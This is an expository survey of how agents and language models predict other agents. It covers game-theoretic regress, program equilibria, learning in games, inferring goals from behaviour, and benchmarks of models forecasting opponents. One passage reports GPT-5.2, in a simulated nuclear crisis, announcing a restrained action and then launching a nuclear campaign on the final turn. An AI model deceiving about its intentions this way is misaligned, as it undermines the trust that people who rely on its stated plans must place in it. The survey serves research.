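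Blandfort and Pawar asked language models to forecast behaviour without giving them any answers from the same case. They measured how often models did things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, and had each model predict its own rates across different conditions. When the models were given the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their own behaviour. The correlation was 0.28 when they were asked the same questions about capable AI agents in general. Frontier models predicted the behaviour of smaller models about as well as their own.

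If computing power were the main limit on accuracy, frontier models should have found smaller models easier to predict than themselves. They did not, which suggests that they relied on a general idea of how AI assistants behave rather than on anything like a simulation. The average measured behaviour of the other models was a better guide than these predictions. It had a correlation of 0.53 with the target's behaviour, without anyone consulting the target, and was slightly less accurate when the target reasoned before answering.

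Blandfort and Pawar tried to predict how models would behave in tests by running the same models on new scenarios resembling those tests. The correlation between each model's behaviour in the new scenarios and in the real tests was only 0.14. Having the target's program is of limited use to a predictor that has to guess which inputs the target will receive.

### Whether more capable targets are harder to predict

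How hard it is to predict such an agent depends on whether the predictor can work out which actions are best. If it can, and the target follows the Boltzmann model with two actions worth 1 and 0, raising β from 1 to 3 reduces the expected log loss of the best possible forecast from 0.84 bits to 0.28. A more capable target is easier to predict in this case because it makes fewer mistakes, and mistakes are hard to foresee.

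Once a target looks further ahead than the predictor, its actions become harder to predict as its ability grows. In the earlier example, a predictor that looks four steps ahead could forecast a four-step target perfectly. If each further step changes the choice in 10% of positions, the predictor would be right about 81% of the time for a six-step target and at least 66% of the time for an eight-step one. So if the predictor's computing power is fixed, a target's actions should become easier to predict as its ability approaches the predictor's, and harder once it passes that level. Forecasts of whether the target will reach its goals should keep improving throughout.

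None of these experiments tests that directly. Smolin and Wilder varied the target's ability but gave the predictor some of the target's answers, while Chung and colleagues varied the type of agent and gave the predictor the agent's plans. Blandfort and Pawar compared predictors and targets of different sizes, but the predictions were too poor to reveal much about the effect of computing power. In a cleaner test, a chess program that always searches to the same depth could forecast the moves and results of programs that search from one to twelve steps ahead.

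## Agents that predict each other

Traders, negotiators and poker players each choose partly by guessing what the others will do, so they change their choices when someone is forecasting them. Forecasting has no such effect on a chess program that always searches to the same depth.

Suppose agents A and B play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent has the other's program and is designed to cooperate exactly when the other does. So A runs B's program to find out what B will do. B's program begins by running A's program, which begins by running B's, and so on without end, so neither agent ever gets an answer.

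If agents A and B each predicted the other by fully simulating it, the overhead of simulation would mean that A needs more steps than B and B needs more steps than A. This is impossible, even with a faster computer, so at least one of them has to predict the other without a full simulation.

### Level-k reasoning

The simplest solution is to stop the reasoning at a fixed depth. In level-k models, which economists developed in the 1990s, a level-0 player doesn't think about the others and makes an obvious choice. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level 0 and chooses the best response. In general, a level-k player assumes that everyone else is level k − 1, so its forecast takes only a fixed number of calculations.

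*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) uses a game in which two players each request between 50 and 70 points. Each player gets its request, plus 24 points if it requested exactly two less than the other player, or 8 if it requested exactly one less. A level-0 player requests 70. A level-1 player expects this and requests 68, for a total of 92. Each further level requests two points less, down to 50 at level 10.

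The disadvantage is that the assumed depth may be wrong. If two level-1 players meet, both request 68 and neither gets a bonus. Either would have received more by requesting 70 without thinking about the other, or by requesting 66, which would have earned 90. Thinking too far ahead is worse, because a level-10 player who meets a level-0 player gets only 50.

Two level-k players cannot both be right about each other's level. A level-3 player is right only if its opponent is level 2, but a level-2 opponent believes the level-3 player is level 1. Cognitive hierarchy models let a player assign probabilities to all the lower levels, which hedges against a wrong guess. But each player still assumes that everyone else thinks less deeply than it does.

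### Simulation that can stop early

Programs that read each other's code can sometimes cooperate without simulating each other. For example, a program could cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against all other programs. If both players use it, neither gains by switching, but changing a single character in one copy would make both defect.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a more robust program that Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the simulated opponent's action. If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating. The program simulating it copies this, as does every program further up the chain, so both players cooperate.

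Each call ends the chain with probability ε, so the expected number of calls is

ε + 2ε(1 − ε) + 3ε(1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε.

For ε = 0.05 this is 20 calls, with about a 1% chance of more than 90. A smaller ε makes the chain longer, while a larger one makes the program easier to exploit. With ε = 0.05, an opponent that always defects gets 5 points one time in twenty and 1 point otherwise. Its average is 1.2 points, much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

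Oesterheld also generalised the program so that it can respond to the simulated action without simply copying it. With probability ε, the program acts as it would in the first round of a repeated game. Otherwise, it responds to the simulated action as if the opponent had played it in the previous round. He proved a correspondence between these programs and strategies for repeated games, so strategies that sustain cooperation when players meet many times can also sustain it in a single game between programs.

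### Proof instead of simulation

A program can also look for a mathematical proof of what its opponent will do. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) includes a program that defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program seem to face the same regress, because each cooperates only if it proves that the other will.

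The two programs do cooperate, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the claim that both programs cooperate. If P has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this from their code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both programs then find that proof and cooperate.

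Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. In 2019 Andrew Critch published a version for bounded searches. If both programs check every proof of up to k characters, and k is large enough, they will find a proof of cooperation. But the search time grows exponentially with k. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 4 × 10^90 strings of up to 300 characters. Checking a supplied proof is much faster, but someone still has to find one for each new opponent.

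If its proof system is sound, this program never cooperates with a defector, whereas Oesterheld's does so with probability ε. But it may defect against an opponent whose cooperation is too hard to prove. It also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although defecting would earn 5 points instead of 3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* includes a stricter variant that also requires a proof that the opponent would probably defect against an unconditional defector.

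The proof-based program and Oesterheld's can cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates, the proof-based program finds it and cooperates, and Oesterheld's program copies its move. Löb's theorem again turns this conditional into a proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates. Both methods require the opponent's source code.

### Reflective oracles

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided the regress in 2015 by assuming a device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device. The device, called a reflective oracle, takes a program and a number p. It answers yes if the program outputs 1 with a probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

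The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would always return yes and the program would never output 1. If it were below one half, the program would always output 1. So the probability must be exactly one half, with the oracle returning yes half the time.

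A fixed-point theorem, similar to the one that guarantees a logical inductor's prices exist, shows that a reflective oracle exists. In principle, agents with access to such an oracle can predict each other accurately while each takes the best action given its predictions. Although one version of the oracle is limit computable, no program can compute a reflective oracle, so a bounded agent can't use one.

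### Learning from past play

Most agents can't read each other's code and have to learn from observed behaviour. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found conditions under which this learning succeeds. In their model, two players play the same game repeatedly. Each starts with a prior over the strategies the other might follow across all the rounds, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to its forecasts. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives the other player's actual strategy a positive probability, however small. If both priors do, then with probability one each player learns to predict the other's play. Their play also approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

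The bound on log loss for combined models explains why a small probability is enough. If the actual strategy has a prior probability of one in a million, the player's total expected log loss over all rounds is at most 20 bits more than if it had known the strategy from the start. The forecasts can't remain wrong by a fixed amount forever, because the extra loss would eventually exceed 20 bits.

It is hard to give each prior a grain of truth, because each player's actual strategy depends on its own prior. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) illustrates this with matching pennies. Players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins a dollar from B if the coins match and loses a dollar to B if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. If A started with a uniform prior and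 B has shown heads in six of ten rounds, A gives heads a probability of 7/12, so A's best response is to show heads with certainty. B reasons in the same way, so each player shows heads with certainty in some rounds and tails with certainty in others. Neither player uses a fixed probability, so neither player's prior includes the other player's actual strategy.

Adding these switching strategies to the priors changes the players' best responses, which may again fall outside the priors. John Nachbar argued in 1997 that this difficulty is general. Suppose a family of strategies includes A's best response, which makes no random choices. If the family treats the players alike, it should also include a strategy for B that works out what A will show and shows the opposite. A should be able to learn to predict any strategy in the family, and would then start winning. But A never wins against B's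 strategy, so A can't be both predicting it and responding optimally. This argument is close to Putnam's argument against computable predictors.

### Matching pennies with uncertain payoffs

Foster and Young proved an impossibility result without assuming anything about the players' priors. They change each payoff in matching pennies by a small random amount, drawn once before play begins. Each player knows its own payoffs but not the other's.

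Suppose A wins $1.02 instead of $1 when both coins show heads, and A's other payoffs are unchanged. If A thinks B is equally likely to show heads or tails, A gains one cent on average by showing heads and nothing by showing tails, so a perfectly rational A shows heads every time. A is willing to randomise only if it thinks B will show heads with a probability of exactly 2/4.02, or about 0.4975.

In every round, at least one player must predict badly. If both predicted well and A were certain to show heads, B would foresee this and show tails, but A would foresee that and show tails too. No pair of certain choices is stable, so at least one player must randomise, which it will do only if it expects exactly the same payoff from heads and tails. There are finitely many possible histories of any given length, and each leads to one forecast. The players' payoffs can take any value within a range,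 so the probability that one of these forecasts makes the two expected payoffs exactly equal is zero.

This argument covers players who care only about the current round. Patient players might settle into a predictable pattern without randomising, so Foster and Young needed a longer proof for them. Because one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, neither can expect to gain much in the future if both predict well. But if A were almost certain to choose one side, B could do better by winning about a dollar in the next round and then tossing a fair coin forever. Both players must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row, which requires A to be indifferent between showing heads in all of those rounds and showing tails in all of them. As before, the payoffs that make A exactly indifferent have a probability of zero.

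With probability one, then, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of its forecasts doesn't go to zero. Foster and Young's working paper says these failures occur in almost every round, while the published version claims only that they occur in a positive fraction of rounds.

The theorem covers any learning rule based on observed play, including rules that no computer could carry out, so unlimited computing power wouldn't help. The players' predictions fail because acting on a forecast gives the opponent a reason to behave differently. Some games don't have this problem. In a single prisoner's dilemma between agents that can't read each other's code, for example, defecting always earns more, so each can easily predict that a selfish opponent will defect. Foster and Young extended their result to every finite game with normally distributed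 changes to the payoffs, but they showed only that the probability of failure is above zero, and it could be very small.

An outside observer may still find regularities. Suppose each player in matching pennies expects the other to play heads and tails with the same frequencies as in past rounds, and chooses the best response to that forecast. Over time, the frequencies of both players' choices approach those of the Nash equilibrium, even though each player's forecasts for the next round remain poor.

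Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, that the more aggressively an AI system trained on historical data exploits patterns in other people's behaviour, the more reason those people have to behave differently, and the faster the patterns disappear. For example, if AI reservation systems make phantom bookings, restaurants might respond by overbooking. Trivedi and colleagues don't measure this effect, and they expect it to be small for weak systems. Unlike Foster and Young, they don't claim that prediction must fail, so a system that retrains faster than others adapt might still predict well.

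### Strategies that contain their own best responses

Jan Leike, working with Taylor and Fallenstein, used a reflective oracle to define a large family of strategies that contains a grain of truth (Leike 2016, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*). The family contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. Because these programs can query the oracle about each other, the best response to a strategy in the family is also in the family. B can still try to show the opposite of what A shows, but A's choice may now depend on a random answer from the oracle, and B can work out only the probability of each option.

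Leike's agents use Thompson sampling. Each agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Leike proved that such agents eventually play approximate Nash equilibria in any unknown computable environment with several agents. Some priors make ordinary Bayesian agents explore too little to discover their mistakes, so he didn't use them.

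Leike avoids Foster and Young's result by dropping their assumption that payoffs can take any value in a continuous range. A program can produce only countably many different payoffs, and the oracle has enough freedom in its answers to make two actions exactly equal in value. Payoffs of limited precision are realistic, but no bounded agent has such an oracle.

Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to drop the assumption of perfect rationality, under which players always take the better action, however little they gain from it. In the example with the $1.02 payoff, A loses half a cent per round on average by tossing a fair coin instead of always showing heads. If both players ignore differences this small and toss fair coins, each can correctly forecast that the other will show heads with probability one half. The boundedly rational inductive agents of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer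 also need no oracle, but their guarantees concern rewards, not how accurately they forecast each other.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) keeps the oracle but drops the assumption that an agent's behaviour is separate from the world it predicts. Its embedded Bayesian agents have a prior over whole universes, each of which includes the agent. An agent predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe, so its choice can be evidence about what similar agents will choose.

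Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma thinks its opponent will make the same choice as it does with probability r, whatever it chooses. It then expects 3r points from cooperating and r + 5(1 − r) from defecting, so cooperating is better if r is above 5/7, or about 71%. For an exact copy, r = 1. Many game theorists would object that the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, and that defecting earns more whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the world.

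Their prior also favours universes with similar agents, because such universes have shorter descriptions. Describing two agents that each run a 1,000-bit program takes about 2,000 bits if the programs are unrelated, but little more than 1,000 if they are the same.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents whose priors contain a grain of truth converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs about itself and the others. Those beliefs can still be wrong about the effects of actions that no agent takes. For example, an agent that always cooperates because it thinks its opponent would copy a defection never finds out whether the opponent would.

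### When prediction has a price

A predictor that can simulate an opponent may have to pay for the computing power. In 2023 Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. For example, suppose Alice can trust Bob or walk away, and Bob can cooperate or defect. Alice can also pay c to simulate Bob and then trust him only if he will cooperate. In each cell below, Alice's payoff comes first.

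| Alice's choice | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Trust | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Simulate, then decide | 1 − c, 1 | −c, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate Bob, he would defect if she trusted him, so she walks away and both get nothing. Now suppose she can simulate him, and he defects with probability d. Her expected payoff is 1 − 2d if she trusts him without simulating and 1 − d − c if she simulates him first. These are equal when d = c. If Alice simulates with probability s and otherwise trusts him, Bob's expected payoff is 1 if he cooperates and 2(1 − s) if he defects. These are equal when s = 1/2.

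If simulating Bob lowers Alice's payoff by 0.1, the game therefore has an equilibrium in which Alice simulates half the time and Bob defects 10% of the time. Alice expects 0.8 and Bob expects 1, so both do better than without simulation. If simulating lowers her payoff by only 0.01, Alice still simulates half the time but Bob defects only 1% of the time. An equilibrium of this kind exists whenever simulating lowers her payoff by less than 0.5. Alice already knows how often Bob defects, so the simulation has to reveal what he will do this time, including the result of any random choice.

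Simulation doesn't guarantee this result. If Bob always defects, Alice's best choice is still to walk away, and Bob then has no reason to change. Kovařík and colleagues also proved that simulation can make both players worse off. Suppose Bob can join a project that gives each player 0.5 points, but if he joins, they must also play matching pennies, where the loser gives the winner one point. Without simulation, each player expects 0.5 points if Bob joins. If Alice can give up 0.1 points to simulate Bob after he joins, she will do so and always win, so Bob stays out and both get nothing.

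In Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's theory, all computation can affect payoffs, not only simulation. Players choose programs, and each player's payoff depends on how much computing its program does as well as on what happens in the game. A game may then have no equilibrium. Suppose that in matching pennies, a small amount is deducted from a player's payoff for choosing at random instead of making a fixed choice. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed choice wins at least as often on average as randomising, and it avoids the deduction, so nobody randomises. But if both choices are fixed, the loser would do better by switching.

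Deducting points for computation can also make cooperation possible. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma 100 times and both play tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Either player could gain 2 points by defecting in the last round, but only if its program counts the rounds. If the deduction for counting is more than 2 points, neither player has a reason to count. Without the deduction, both would defect in the last round. Neither would then have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

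### Language models and level-k opponents

Zhang and Sarkar tested four language models on four games against opponents of levels 0 to 9. They first checked that each level leads to a different action, since in some commonly used games a level-2 player acts just like a level-0 player. In one game, five players sit in a ring, and players at successive levels choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on, so a model can't find the answer by subtracting the same number each time.

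In one condition, the researchers described the opponent's depth of reasoning to the models. In the other, the models had to work it out from 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random errors. The table shows the lowest and highest percentages of correct choices among the four models. The figures for the condition with past moves are from the lowest of three error levels.

| Game | Told the opponent's depth | Shown 30 past moves |
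|---|---|---|
| Requesting 50–70 points | 49.0–91.0 | 80.5–90.5 |
| Five-player ring | 41.1–86.7 | 55.0–65.6 |
| Auction in which every bidder pays | 54.0–92.5 | 10.0–18.0 |
| Dividing 20 points | 49.0–88.0 | 0.5–2.5 |

When told the opponent's depth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest in every game, while the other models scored between 71.1% and 92.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choice was still within one level of the right answer at least 91% of the time. It usually calculated each best response correctly but calculated the wrong number of them.

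The scoring method, rather than a failure to predict, may be largely responsible for the scores of 0.5–2.5%. In that game, each player requests between 1 and 20 points and gets them if the two requests add up to 20 or less. Otherwise, the player with the lower request gets 80% of it and the other player gets nothing. A level-1 opponent should request 19, and Zhang and Sarkar count 18 as the correct reply. But under the formula that generated the past moves, this opponent requests 19 only 41% of the time and usually requests less. Against this opponent, a request of 18 earns an average of 5.9 points, while 15 earns 10.5. A model that made the most profitable reply would therefore be marked wrong. In the game with requests of 50–70, a level-1 opponent makes its best response about 96% of the time, so the most profitable reply is also the one counted as correct.

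Models did better in trials where they wrote explicitly about what the opponent expected them to do. DeepSeek v4 Pro, for example, was right in 21.4% of those trials and 10.4% of the others. Writing about the opponent's expectations may not have caused the difference, because models may do it more often when the problem is easier.

### Forecasting opponents that adapt

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested language models in a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places, which has the same structure as matching pennies. The opponents were programs that learned from the model's moves. The simplest estimated how often the model chose each place, and more advanced ones also modelled how the model was learning about them. Xie and colleagues specified every opponent's rules, so they knew its exact beliefs and the probability of each of its moves.

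Against one of the more advanced opponents, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters lost an average of 13.0 points per 50-round match as seeker and 16.1 as hider. It won 37% of rounds as seeker and 34% as hider, whereas tossing a coin would have won half. The version with 3 billion parameters lost less. In this game, a player that makes predictable choices does worse than one that doesn't try to predict.

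To find the source of the errors, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 different kinds of information about recorded matches. When it had the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the probability of the next move to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. Without the rules, it estimated the opponent's beliefs with an average squared error of 0.027, which is worse than the 0.013 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. When the researchers gave it the opponent's actual beliefs, the error of its forecasts of the opponent's moves fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and it chose the best action in 96.3% of decisions, up from 66.7%.

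GPT-5.4 could therefore do the calculation but had trouble inferring from past moves what to calculate. The improvement from correct beliefs may overstate how well it uses them, because a simple rule can predict an opponent's likely move from the opponent's belief. The 54 decisions also came from only six matches. A smaller model that the researchers trained to forecast moves showed a similar pattern, with an error of 0.012 when it was given the opponent's type and settings and 0.052 when it wasn't.

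### Predictions in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players forecast the other's action, announced an intention and then acted at the same time, but they didn't have to do what they had announced. Payne placed the actions on a scale from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war, but the models saw only written descriptions of the actions.

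In games without a deadline, the average forecast error was 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. These averages mean little on their own, since an opponent that often repeats its last action is easy to forecast. GPT-5.2 also tended to underestimate aggression, by 43 points on average.

Some of the worst errors came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four games that had no deadline but won six of the eight that did, often after long restraint. On the second-last turn of one game against Gemini, it announced an action rated 350 but took one rated 80. From this, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons on the last turn too and make a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign rated 725, which a random accident in the simulation raised to 1,000.

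In a second game, an accident also made Gemini's error look larger than it was. Gemini forecast a nuclear threat and GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, but the accident turned that warning into full nuclear war. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the rest of its scenario.

A long record of restraint is weak evidence about the last turn. A strategy that is always restrained and one that attacks only on the last turn produce the same behaviour on every earlier turn, so observing those turns can't change their relative probabilities. If a predictor starts by giving the first strategy 99% and the second 1%, it will still give an attack on the last turn a probability of 1%, however many turns it has watched. If the attack comes, the predictor's log loss is 6.6 bits. The prior contains a grain of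 truth, and the loss is no larger than the bound for combined models allows, but the predictor learns the opponent's strategy only when the game is over.

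## What missing information about another agent costs

A predictor can seldom read its target's program or ask about its goals. It usually has only a record of what the target did, and the same record can fit very different goals. The missing-information term in the earlier division of log loss measures how much this ignorance adds to the expected loss. The term is zero if the target would act the same way whatever the hidden fact was. If an opponent has secret orders either to accept an offer or to refuse it, with equal probability, the term is one bit.

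### Goals and mistakes

Suppose a diner has chosen cake over fruit every day for a year. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by two parts. A reward function gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner turns the reward function into behaviour. At least three combinations fit the diner:

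- The diner values cake at 1 and fruit at 0, and picks the option with the highest value.
- The diner values cake at −1 and fruit at 0, and picks the option with the lowest value.
- The diner values everything equally and follows a fixed rule to take the cake.

All three predict cake tomorrow, so an observer who only wants to forecast that choice doesn't need to know which is true. A friend who orders for the diner does need to know, because the friend should order cake in the first case, fruit in the second, and either in the third.

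More observation doesn't settle what the diner wants. If the kitchen adds a spoiled dish and the diner leaves it alone, one can still claim that the diner wanted it more than the cake and again failed to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the problem remains even if the observer knows in advance what the agent does in every situation. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, even if it is only a planner that ignores the reward function.

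When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, and Solomonoff's predictor likewise gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose the shortest program for the agent's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. No combination of a planner and a reward function that produces this behaviour can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward function is itself a program for the behaviour. Combinations like the three above consist of the behaviour plus a few instructions, perhaps 1,020 bits in all. A realistic account of a person also has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. If that account takes 1,200 bits, it gets 2^−180 times the weight of one of those unrealistic combinations. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds only a few bits, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their opposite.

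Armstrong and Mindermann proved the claims about silly and reversed explanations for any programming language in which the necessary operations are short. They only conjecture that the realistic account is longer, though they give reasons. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include many such details. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which choices are mistakes.

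### What restores an answer

An observer can recover an agent's goals by assuming something about how the agent makes mistakes. Suppose a diner choosing between cake and fruit takes the cake 73% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1, equals β times the difference in value between cake and fruit. If β = 1, cake is worth about 1 more than fruit, and if β = 0.5, it is worth about 2 more. If β = −1, which describes someone who tends to choose badly, cake is worth about 1 less. The choices determine only the product of β and the difference in value. Assuming that β is positive settles which option the diner prefers, and assuming a particular value for β settles by how much.

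Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they define what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't be learned from observation. The Boltzmann assumption is often wrong, since people make systematic errors as well as random ones. An observer who relies on it will wrongly conclude that someone who keeps putting off the dentist would rather have toothache than treatment. Inference-budget models assume instead that the agent stops searching too early, so an observer can infer what it wants from its choices on easy problems. Other researchers build specific biases into their models, such as short-sighted planning. People often agree when they judge each other's goals, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that humans share such assumptions without having learned them from observation.

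### Known goals and unknown beliefs

A predictor that knows a target's goal may still not know its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much this matters when the environment changes. They assume that the target has a world model, which is a set of rules about what causes what, and takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the target is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the results of each action in the familiar environment are exactly right. The predictor also knows the results of every action in that environment, as if it had unlimited data.

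In their simplest example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and wants patients to recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure | 40% | 40% (all of them) | 20% (half of them) |
| Other | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 60% | 40% |

The percentages are all shares of the whole group. In this environment the AI prescribes A, and anyone with the data can predict that.

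Now suppose all patients also take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. The data still apply to the 40% who had good blood pressure anyway. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to A or B when a drug has corrected their blood pressure, so anywhere from none to all of them might recover. Total recovery could be anywhere from 40% to 100% with A and from 20% to 80% with B, which puts the advantage of A over B between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Bellot and colleagues give one world model in which A cures 80% and B 20%, and another in which A cures 40% and B 80%. Both reproduce the old data perfectly. The AI may hold either model, so the predictor can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment, however long it computes.

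To rule out B, the predictor needs A's worst case to be better than B's best case. Suppose the treatments don't affect blood pressure, a share q of patients already had the new value, and A's recovery rate among those patients is higher than B's by g. The worst case for A minus the best case for B is

qg − (1 − q),

so the predictor can rule out B exactly when g is greater than (1 − q)/q. In the example, q is 0.4 and g is 0.5, which gives −0.4 again.

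| Share of cases in which the new condition already held | Advantage needed to rule out the worse action |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | Impossible |
| 60% | More than 0.67 |
| 80% | More than 0.25 |
| 90% | More than 0.11 |
| 99% | More than 0.01 |

So the old data settle the matter only if the new environment was already the usual case, or if one action was much better than the other. Bellot and colleagues prove a more general version of this condition that also covers targets that see information about each case before they act. They show that the condition is exact, meaning that whenever it fails for an action, some world model that fits all the data makes that action the best one.

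Observing a grounded target in further environments can narrow the range. If the target knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the predictor can't rule out anything, whatever the old data were. Loosening the assumptions widens the range. If the AI's beliefs are only approximately right (within 0.1 on a standard measure of distance), the lower limit on A's advantage falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the AI pursues a substitute goal that is met in at least 90% of recoveries, the limit falls to −0.64. A target with limited computing power may miss small differences in value, so the predictor can rule out an action only if another is better by more than some margin λ.

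These are worst-case limits. A doctor would not consider every world model that fits the table equally likely, and a predictor with sensible views about medicine could still forecast that the AI will probably prescribe A. But the forecast would depend on those views, and no amount of data from the old environment could correct them.

### Recovering motives and beliefs from play

Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, tested how well a trained classifier can recover an agent's hidden character from its actions. They had a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play a text adventure on a grid of a hundred rooms. In each game it played one of 36 characters, each pairing one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine belief systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which range from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil". After filtering, 10,338 games remained,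 with about 1.2 million steps.

The classifiers identified the motivation in 98–100% of games but the belief system in only 34.0%, compared with 11% for guessing. They recovered 1.95 of the 2.00 bits needed to specify the motivation and 0.52 of the 3.17 bits for the beliefs. Chaotic evil characters were the easiest to recognise, at 59.4%, and lawful neutral ones the hardest, at 23.2%. Starace and Soule explain that few belief systems would account for a betrayal, whereas a character might help a stranger out of kindness, because the rules demand it, or to keep a balance between good and evil.

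Neither more evidence nor a larger model of the same kind helped much. The accuracy of a recurrent network (one that reads a game step by step) rose from 19.2% to 23.0% when the researchers raised the share of rooms that tested beliefs from 30% to 81% and let the network read questions the character asked. A recurrent network with 5.55 million parameters did worse than one with 1.79 million. Switching to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, raised the best accuracy from 24% to 34.0%. At least some of the missing accuracy was therefore due to the predictor. Starace and Soule say they can't tell how much of the rest a better predictor could recover.

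Part of the difficulty may be that the characters didn't always act on their assigned beliefs. In one example, a warden offers a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners. The character reports the abuse to the authorities, and this scores 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with its role. If Llama's safety training kept it from acting out evil beliefs, those beliefs affected its behaviour less and were harder for a classifier to detect. The game also gave closely related belief systems identical scores in some encounters. The 34% is therefore weak evidence about how well an observer could infer beliefs that really guide an agent.

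The classifiers also depended heavily on the model that generated their training data. On games played by three other language models, they identified the motivation 59–64% of the time and the belief system 11–22% of the time. A predictor applied to a new kind of agent has a version of the problem Bellot and colleagues describe, because its data come from a different environment.

### More games or more thought

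In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) gave a predictor 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 complete earlier games by an AI agent and had it forecast whether that agent would accept the current offer. Students had built the 91 target agents for a competition, all based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models but with different prompts and rules. The agents played two games with written messages: bargaining, in which two agents divide a sum of money that may shrink with delay, and negotiation, in which a buyer and a seller agree on a price.

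The researchers compared two methods. The first gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the earlier games and asked it for the answer. The second was a statistical model that had the earlier games and also up to 3,000 decisions by 13 other agents. Its inputs included the internal activity of a small language model that had read the current game. The scores below are the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen accepted offer as more acceptable than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is chance.

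| Method and game | 0 games | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model, bargaining | 0.666 | 0.719 | 0.754 | 0.793 | 0.831 |
| Statistical model, negotiation | 0.738 | 0.782 | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.826 |
| Asking Gemini, negotiation | 0.486 | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.713 | 0.785 |

In bargaining, each doubling of the number of games from 2 to 16 raised the statistical model's score by about 0.04. In negotiation, the statistical model did better without seeing any of the target's games than Gemini did after seeing eight. Records of other agents can evidently substitute for records of the target, as long as the agents are similar enough.

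Gemini did not reason before answering in these tests. In a pilot with five targets per game, Shapira and colleagues also let it use up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning:

| Game | Earlier games seen | No reasoning | Up to 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0 | 0.628 | 0.656 |
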